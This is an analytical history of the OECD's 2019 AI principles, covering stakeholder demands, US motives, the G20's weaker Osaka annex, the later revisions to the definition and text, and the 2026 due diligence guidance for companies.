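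TUAC had wanted firmer versions of most of this. The Recommendation does not mention a transition fund, and it covers collective bargaining only by implication, as one of the recognised labour rights. It does not require systems to be simulated or validated, and it does not include audits or privacy impact assessments, though it says AI actors should manage risks to privacy, security and safety, as well as the risk of bias. TUAC's demand for human command over AI was reduced to the capacity for human determination, and the right to an explanation became information that AI actors "should" provide. The unions may not have been solely responsible for the provisions that were included, since governments with strong labour ministries had their own reasons to want them.

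Civil society had a similar result on fairness, accountability and transparency, but secured no prohibitions. EPIC's *OECD Announces AI Principles, 42 Nations Endorse* (2019) credited CSISAC with a key role and welcomed "requirements" in those three areas, although the Recommendation is not binding. The Recommendation contains no red lines. It does not ban general-purpose scoring of citizens or secret profiles, nor does it ban autonomous weapons, which a few participants had raised in 2016. It says the decision to retire a system "may occur at any point" during its operation, but does not require termination even when humans can no longer control the system. EPIC's announcement repeated Rotenberg's earlier call for the United States and other democracies to establish red lines, so the organisation evidently regarded that work as unfinished.

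American business was content. USCIB (2019) stressed in its statement that the principles "are not prescriptive".

### Why the United States signed

The American signature drew particular attention because President Trump's administration had been pulling away from international agreements, including the Paris climate accord. Michael Kratsios, the president's deputy assistant for technology policy, gave the official reasons for signing in a speech at the OECD on 21 May, the day before the adoption. LittleSis, a website that tracks powerful people, has a copy of the speech.

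Kratsios argued that a rush to impose "onerous and duplicative regulations" would hand America's competitive edge to authoritarian governments and stop new technologies from developing. He said policy should be proportionate to AI's actual effects and based on evidence, and that the only way to gather the evidence was "to allow innovation in the first place". Research on difficult issues should therefore come before any proposal to regulate. This argument is stronger for uses of AI that do not exist yet than for credit scoring or recruitment, where systems were already making or influencing decisions about people and a government could study the results. Kratsios also assumed that rules mainly slow adoption. In the preamble to the Recommendation, the Council instead treated trustworthiness as a key factor in whether people adopt AI, as Weitzner had argued at MIT in January.

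Kratsios emphasised the parts of the Recommendation that suited him. He told the audience that it called for "flexible, light touch policy environments", though the Council did not use the words "light touch". He also said the principles it reaffirmed included free, fair and reciprocal markets, which do not appear in the text. He left out its references to social justice and labour rights.

Still, the text fitted American policy well. In February 2019 Trump had signed an executive order on AI that called for more research, open data, training and work with international partners. In *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles*, Fiona Alexander (2019) of the US Commerce Department cited the order in explaining the decision to join. She also described the OECD as a venue where the country could "continue to promote a pro-innovation agenda" among governments that shared its democratic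 values. China's absence was presumably part of the appeal. MIT Technology Review contrasted the principles with China's use of face recognition to watch ethnic groups associated with dissent.

European regulation was probably another consideration for the United States. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a binding privacy law, had applied since May 2018, and American companies with European customers had to comply with it. According to National Observer's *Forty-two countries adopt principles for artificial intelligence* (2019), an unnamed OECD official said that the United States wanted to keep some control over international agreements on technology and worried that Europeans were becoming the world's rule-setters. This is a single anonymous remark from the OECD, not from Washington, but it is believable because it matches Alexander's reasons for valuing the OECD and because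 a non-binding text with American support was a natural alternative to another European law.

Anne Carblanc, who had promised the 2016 forum that the OECD would follow up on AI, told the same newspaper that the Americans had been "making compromises with the other countries and stakeholders" throughout the negotiation. She did not list the compromises there. They may have included the references to social justice and labour rights, since Kratsios passed over them. Her emphasis differs from the official's, but their accounts are compatible, since a government that wants to shape a text has to take part in the negotiation and give some things up. The Americans seem to have given up little on regulation. They did not have to accept any new rule, and the Council left open whether AI needed one.

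### The European guidelines and the Franco-Canadian panel

The EU had published its own *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019, six weeks before the OECD's ministers met. The European Commission had appointed 52 experts from industry, research and civil society to write them, with no government representatives. Like the OECD Recommendation, the guidelines are voluntary, but they run to 38 pages. They start from four ethical principles, turn these into seven requirements, such as human oversight and accountability, and add a questionnaire that developers can use to check a product.

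Two 2019 comparisons of the EU and OECD texts seem to conflict. Gasparotti (2019), in *EU and OECD Ethics Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence*, found no major difference in content and could fit all seven EU requirements under the OECD's five principles. Clarke measured both documents against a list of 50 principles he had compiled from earlier publications. The EU guidelines covered 37 and the OECD text 20, even though he gave credit for partial or weak coverage.

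The two findings are compatible because Gasparotti and Clarke measured different things. Gasparotti compared themes, and the themes are much the same. Clarke counted specific duties, such as auditing safeguards, testing the validity of results and consulting the people affected, and a short text will always score poorly on such a count. He also gave every item equal weight. But developers need this kind of detail, and Gasparotti agreed that the OECD's brevity made it difficult to assess whether a product complied. He nevertheless advised the EU against making its guidelines binding, because Europe was already behind the United States and China in AI. This argument from a European think tank is close to Kratsios's.

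In late 2018 France and Canada announced an international panel of AI experts modelled on the UN's climate science panel, and they gave more details at a meeting of G7 digital ministers in May 2019. The panel would assess evidence, whereas the OECD and the EU were setting norms, so it overlapped more with the OECD's analytical work than with the Recommendation. The OECD Council told CDEP to take account of work in other international forums, and the Secretariat named the panel as one of these, along with the EU, UNESCO and the Council of Europe.

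### Was it toothless?

Critics thought the principles too vague to matter. Pressman and Lashinsky (2019) called them "mostly fluffy stuff" in *Fortune*'s newsletter, *Data Sheet—Trump's Smart Move on Artificial Intelligence*, but thought it better for the United States to join than not. Clarke argued that a weak text does harm, because companies and governments that want to use AI carelessly can point to it as their standard. *The Gender Code* (2025), a study of how international AI documents treat gender, described the Recommendation as "brief and general" and found that it contains no focused discussion of bias. The study also found the generality somewhat useful, since people could invoke several of the principles against harms that the Council did not spell out.

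The OECD replied that its non-binding texts had shaped law before. It cited its corporate governance principles and the Privacy Guidelines of 1980, which it said underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia. Jessica Cussins Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, gave another reason for optimism in The Hill's *3 reasons you should pay attention to the OECD AI principles*. If even a few of the most powerful members put the principles into national policy, she argued, those members might have enough influence over the multinational companies that lead AI development to set a standard for the world.

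The privacy Guidelines are a real precedent, but a less favourable one than the OECD suggested. The first European data protection laws were older than the Guidelines, which partly summarised an existing movement. Clarke added that the OECD then failed to build on them, and that the later advances came from the Council of Europe's convention and from EU law, ending with the GDPR. Judging by this history, a Recommendation can give governments a common starting point, but other bodies have to write the enforceable rules.

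The first five years of the AI Recommendation fit that pattern fairly well. In its report to the Council, the OECD (2024) found that Italy, South Korea, Lithuania and Turkey had used the principles in their national AI strategies, and that Britain and Israel had based their own non-binding principles on them. Some Adherents, however, reported difficulties in putting the principles into practice, mainly in turning such general values into practical measures. Several also said that the principles might not be enough to deal with AI's risks without regulation. These reports from governments that had signed the Recommendation support the charge of vagueness.

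The report is less useful as evidence that the Recommendation changed what governments did. It relies largely on countries' own accounts of their policies, and it found progress on all ten principles and recommendations. It also notes that 41 Adherents had a national AI strategy by 2024, up from only a few countries in 2017. But many governments would have written a strategy anyway as the technology spread.

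The influence on binding law is easiest to trace in the definitions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists supplying vocabulary for domestic law as a practical use of soft law, citing the EU's AI Act, which adopted the OECD's updated definition of an AI system. Clarke concluded in May 2019 that the OECD appeared to have ceded dominance in AI to the EU, as it had in data protection. The EU later wrote the binding law, but it used the OECD's definition to decide which systems the law covers.

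## The G20's use of the principles at Osaka, and their later life

Eighteen days after OECD ministers adopted the Recommendation, the G20's ministers agreed to a text that copied most of its wording. The G20, a forum of large economies, consisted in 2019 of 19 countries and the European Union. Thirteen of the 19 had signed the Recommendation in May. China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa had not, and those six contain more than two-fifths of the world's people. The G20 has no founding treaty and no permanent staff, so the country holding the yearly presidency has considerable control over the agenda. Japan held it in 2019 and had promoted the OECD's work on AI from the start.

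### Tsukuba and Osaka

Yoichi Iida was the Japanese official in charge of the drafting. He had chaired the G7 working group that proposed an international discussion of AI principles in 2016. In 2019 he chaired the G20's Digital Economy Task Force, which prepared the wording for ministers and leaders, according to GPAI's short biography, *Yoichi Iida*. By November he was also the incoming chair of CDEP.

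G20 ministers for trade and for the digital economy met jointly for the first time in Tsukuba on 8 and 9 June. AI was new to G20 talks. On the opening day, The Japan Times (2019) reported that attention was on whether the ministers could agree on the OECD's principles, which China and Russia had not signed. It expected consensus to be difficult on some issues, above all trade, where American and Chinese interests clashed.

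In their joint statement, the G20 ministers committed to a human-centred approach to AI, "guided by" a set of G20 AI Principles (G20, 2019). They attached the principles as an annex, stating that they were non-binding and came from the OECD Recommendation. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications noted in *Result of the G20 Ibaraki-Tsukuba Ministerial Meeting on Trade and Digital Economy* (2019) that this was the G20's first agreement on AI principles.

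The heads of government met in Osaka on 28 and 29 June. In their declaration, they repeated the commitment and wrote that they "welcome the non-binding G20 AI Principles" (G20, 2019). They used the stronger verb "endorse" in the same document for principles on infrastructure investment and whistleblower protection. In its 2024 report on the Recommendation, the OECD wrote that leaders had endorsed the AI principles too, which slightly overstates what they did.

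### The two texts compared

In November 2019 Iida chaired an OECD session at the Internet Governance Forum in Berlin. Karine Perset of the OECD Secretariat told the audience that the G20 had committed to "similar" principles, and Iida corrected her, saying they were identical. The live captions of the Internet Governance Forum's *OF #39 Artificial Intelligence* (2019) record the exchange, but they may contain errors. Iida was right about the five principles and the five recommendations to governments, where the G20 changed almost nothing except British spelling to American. The G20 also kept the advice that governments should work together "in the OECD", although eight G20 countries were not OECD members.

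He was wrong about the rest of the document. In its annex, the G20 (2019) kept the ten numbered provisions and replaced or removed nearly everything around them:

| Part of the text | OECD, May 2019 | G20, June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| The five principles | Adherents should "promote and implement" them, and so should AI actors | The G20 "supports" them |
| The five recommendations to governments | Adherents should implement them, with special attention to small and medium-sized firms | The G20 "takes note of" them |
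| How to read the principles | Together, as a whole | Omitted |
| Preamble | Cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and existing laws that apply to AI | Omitted |
| Definitions | Five terms, including "AI system" and "AI actors" | Omitted |
| Follow-up | CDEP gives guidance, monitors implementation and reports to the Council | Omitted |

A government that supports a principle approves of it but has not promised to do anything. In diplomatic usage, taking note of a text is weaker, since it means acknowledging the text without approving it. The G20 governments supported the principles, which mostly concern AI actors, but only took note of the recommendations, which concern governments, so they backed the duties of AI actors more firmly than their own. In their statement, the ministers called the annex "guidance for consideration by policy makers".

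The annex's lack of definitions matters most for the term "AI actors", because four of the five principles address them. The OECD's definition includes organisations that deploy or operate AI, but someone reading the annex alone could take the term to mean only developers. A bank that bought its credit-scoring software could then argue that the supplier owed a rejected applicant an explanation. A footnote in the annex cites the OECD's text, which contains the definition, but the G20 did not adopt that definition.

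Without the preamble, the annex has no reference point for "human rights" or "democratic values", so each government can interpret the terms by its own standards. The annex also lacks the OECD's reminder that existing laws, such as those on consumer protection, already apply to AI. Because the G20 omitted the instruction to read the principles together, a government can more easily emphasise growth and pass over transparency. Losing the clause on small firms matters less, because the ministers discussed the costs of AI for such firms in their main statement.

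The largest practical difference is probably that no body monitors how governments implement the G20 text. An Adherent knows that CDEP will report on implementation and that other governments will see the results. The G20 ministers offered only to share information, for instance through an online repository of digital policies that the G20 created in 2018.

These omissions changed little for the 13 countries that had already signed the Recommendation, because their commitment at the OECD still stood. The other six were committed only through the annex, which let them accept the principles without signing an instrument of an organisation they did not belong to.

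### China and other governments outside the OECD

A speaker from China told the Berlin session that her country's principles contained similar concepts, such as trustworthy and human-centric AI and risk management. She said China also stressed developing AI, including to reduce poverty. Iida replied that he personally had found it very impressive to reach agreement on the G20 principles with the Chinese government too.

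The Chinese speaker was presumably referring to the governance principles that an expert group in her country published on 17 June 2019, eight days after the Tsukuba meeting. DigiChina published an English translation, *Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'* (2019). The experts wanted to coordinate the development of AI with its governance and to make sure that it was safe. *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Wang and Gong, 2019), a report by the state broadcaster, mentioned pilot zones in Beijing and Shanghai where more concrete measures would follow. Eight days is very little time to draft such a document, so the overlap more likely came from Chinese experts following the same international debate than from a response to the G20.

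President Xi Jinping gave the clearest sign of China's view in his November 2020 speech to the G20 leaders, *Together, Let Us Fight COVID-19 and Create a Better Future* (Xi, 2020). He proposed a meeting on AI "to advance the G20 AI Principles" and did not mention the OECD. In the same passage, he called for the United Nations to lead on the digital economy. China belongs to the G20 and the UN but not to the OECD, so it had an obvious reason to prefer the G20's version of the principles, though the two texts were nearly the same.

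At the Berlin session, Robert Strayer of the US State Department described the OECD principles as an agreement among democracies on their shared values. He contrasted those democracies with China, where, he said, the authorities had used face recognition to identify people and send them to camps. He also praised Japan for the G20 principles, in which China had already accepted, word for word, the OECD provision that AI actors should respect human rights and democratic values. Governments with such different practices could agree on the wording partly because it didn't commit them to a particular interpretation and nobody would check whether they followed it.

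The G20 still made some use of the principles in July 2020, when its digital ministers, under Saudi Arabia's presidency, reaffirmed their support and listed examples of national policies. They grouped the examples under headings such as research investment and the digital ecosystem, according to Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Ministers reiterate commitment to promoting human-centred AI*. These headings come from the recommendations to governments, which the G20 had only noted a year earlier.

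Singapore, a guest at Tsukuba, thought the principles important but insufficient. Its representative told the Berlin session that companies needed something they could apply, and that Singapore had issued a detailed framework for companies in January 2019. Singapore still signed the Recommendation later, as did Egypt, which had also been a guest at Tsukuba and was the first African country to join.

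By December 2023 there were 46 Adherents, and none of the six G20 countries was among them. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025. The OECD's overview of the principles now gives the total as 47. That figure may be out of date, because Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) reported ten non-member Adherents, which with the OECD's 38 members makes 48.

India was not among the Adherents the OECD listed in December 2023, but it helps to run a programme for carrying out the principles through the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). GPAI, which grew out of the Franco-Canadian plan for an expert panel, merged its work with the OECD's in July 2024, when India held the chair. The OECD describes the purpose of the merged partnership as putting its AI principles into practice. By February 2026 the partnership had 46 member countries, including India, Senegal and Serbia.

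### The Observatory

The OECD opened its online AI Policy Observatory in February 2020, a few months later than planned. By January 2024 its database held 1,020 policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, 850 of them reported by Adherents and the EU. The OECD now says the database covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. It has an entry for China's governance principles of June 2019, so the OECD tracks at least some policies of governments that never agreed to monitoring.

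National officials supply much of the information, and a long list of initiatives is weak evidence that any of them works. The OECD has since gone beyond counting initiatives with its OECD.AI Index of 2026, which uses indicators from a range of sources to score countries on how far they have implemented the Recommendation. Philip Lane, the European Central Bank's chief economist, used the index in a speech in March 2026, according to the OECD's list of citations.

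### A new definition and a revised text

The OECD Council changed its definition of an AI system on 8 November 2023, about a year after the release of ChatGPT. The 2019 definition had referred to "human-defined objectives" and to predictions, recommendations or decisions. The new one covers a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", for explicit or implicit objectives. The Council added "content" to the list of outputs so that systems that write text or make images clearly qualify. It also recognised that some systems keep adapting after deployment.

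Dropping "human-defined" lets the definition cover systems whose objectives nobody has written down, such as those that learned their objectives from training data. The word "infers" may narrow the definition a little. A bank's hand-made points table is harder to argue for as an AI system than it was under the 2019 wording, because people have specified every step and the program has nothing to infer.

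Binding law has drawn on this definition more than on any other part of the Recommendation. Besides the EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe used it in its convention on AI, which binds the countries that ratify it. The OECD says the United States and the United Nations also use its definition and its account of the AI lifecycle, both of which the G20 had left out, though the OECD is counting guidance as well as legislation.

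Ministers revised the rest of the Recommendation on 3 May 2024. The main addition on safety in the OECD's current text is that mechanisms should exist to ensure that people can override, repair or safely decommission an AI system that risks causing undue harm or "exhibit[s] undesired behaviour". Civil society groups had asked in 2018 for a duty to terminate any system that humans could no longer control. The new clause recommends that people be able to shut a system down, "as appropriate", but does not specify when they must do so. However, it applies before control is lost, when a shutdown is still possible.

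The revision also says AI actors should guard against misuse and address misinformation that AI amplifies, and it replaces "capacity for human determination" with "human agency and oversight". A bank, for example, should now tell a loan applicant about the sources of the data as well as the factors and logic behind her score, but only "where feasible and useful". At the Berlin session in 2019, an audience member had asked whether organisations should refrain from using AI systems they could not explain in plain words. The governments that revised the text did not go that far, but they kept the applicant's ability to challenge the result and did not apply the feasibility condition to it.

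CDEP's successor, the Digital Policy Committee, must next report on implementation by 2029 and then at least every ten years. These changes did not alter the G20's 2019 annex, so the provisions that Iida called identical now differ.

### Guidance for companies

In 2024 some Adherents had told the OECD that they found it hard to turn the principles into practical measures. The most detailed response so far is the *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which the OECD published on 19 February 2026, according to Petterson, in *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. It combines the AI principles with the OECD's older Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, a code of conduct for international business. The OECD sets out six steps. For a bank with a credit-scoring system, they might look like this:

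1. The bank writes responsible conduct into its policies and management systems.
2. It looks for actual and potential harm, such as low scores for reliable borrowers from one district.
3. It stops, prevents or reduces the harm, perhaps by retraining the model.
4. It tracks whether the change has worked.
5. It communicates what it has done.
6. Where appropriate, it provides a remedy for the people it harmed, or helps others to do so.

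The guidance is voluntary, and the OECD says that not every practical example in it will suit every company. The sixth step still addresses a gap in the 2019 principles, which let people challenge a result but do not specify what they should receive if they are right. The connection with the multinational guidelines may also help, because governments that have signed those guidelines run national contact points, which accept complaints about companies and can offer mediation but cannot impose penalties. A rejected borrower could complain to one about a multinational bank.

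Civil society groups and unions had pressed for a stronger text for two years. OECD Watch, a network that monitors how companies and governments apply the guidelines, was disappointed that the final version did not identify many of AI's risks to people and the environment, but still called the guidance useful.
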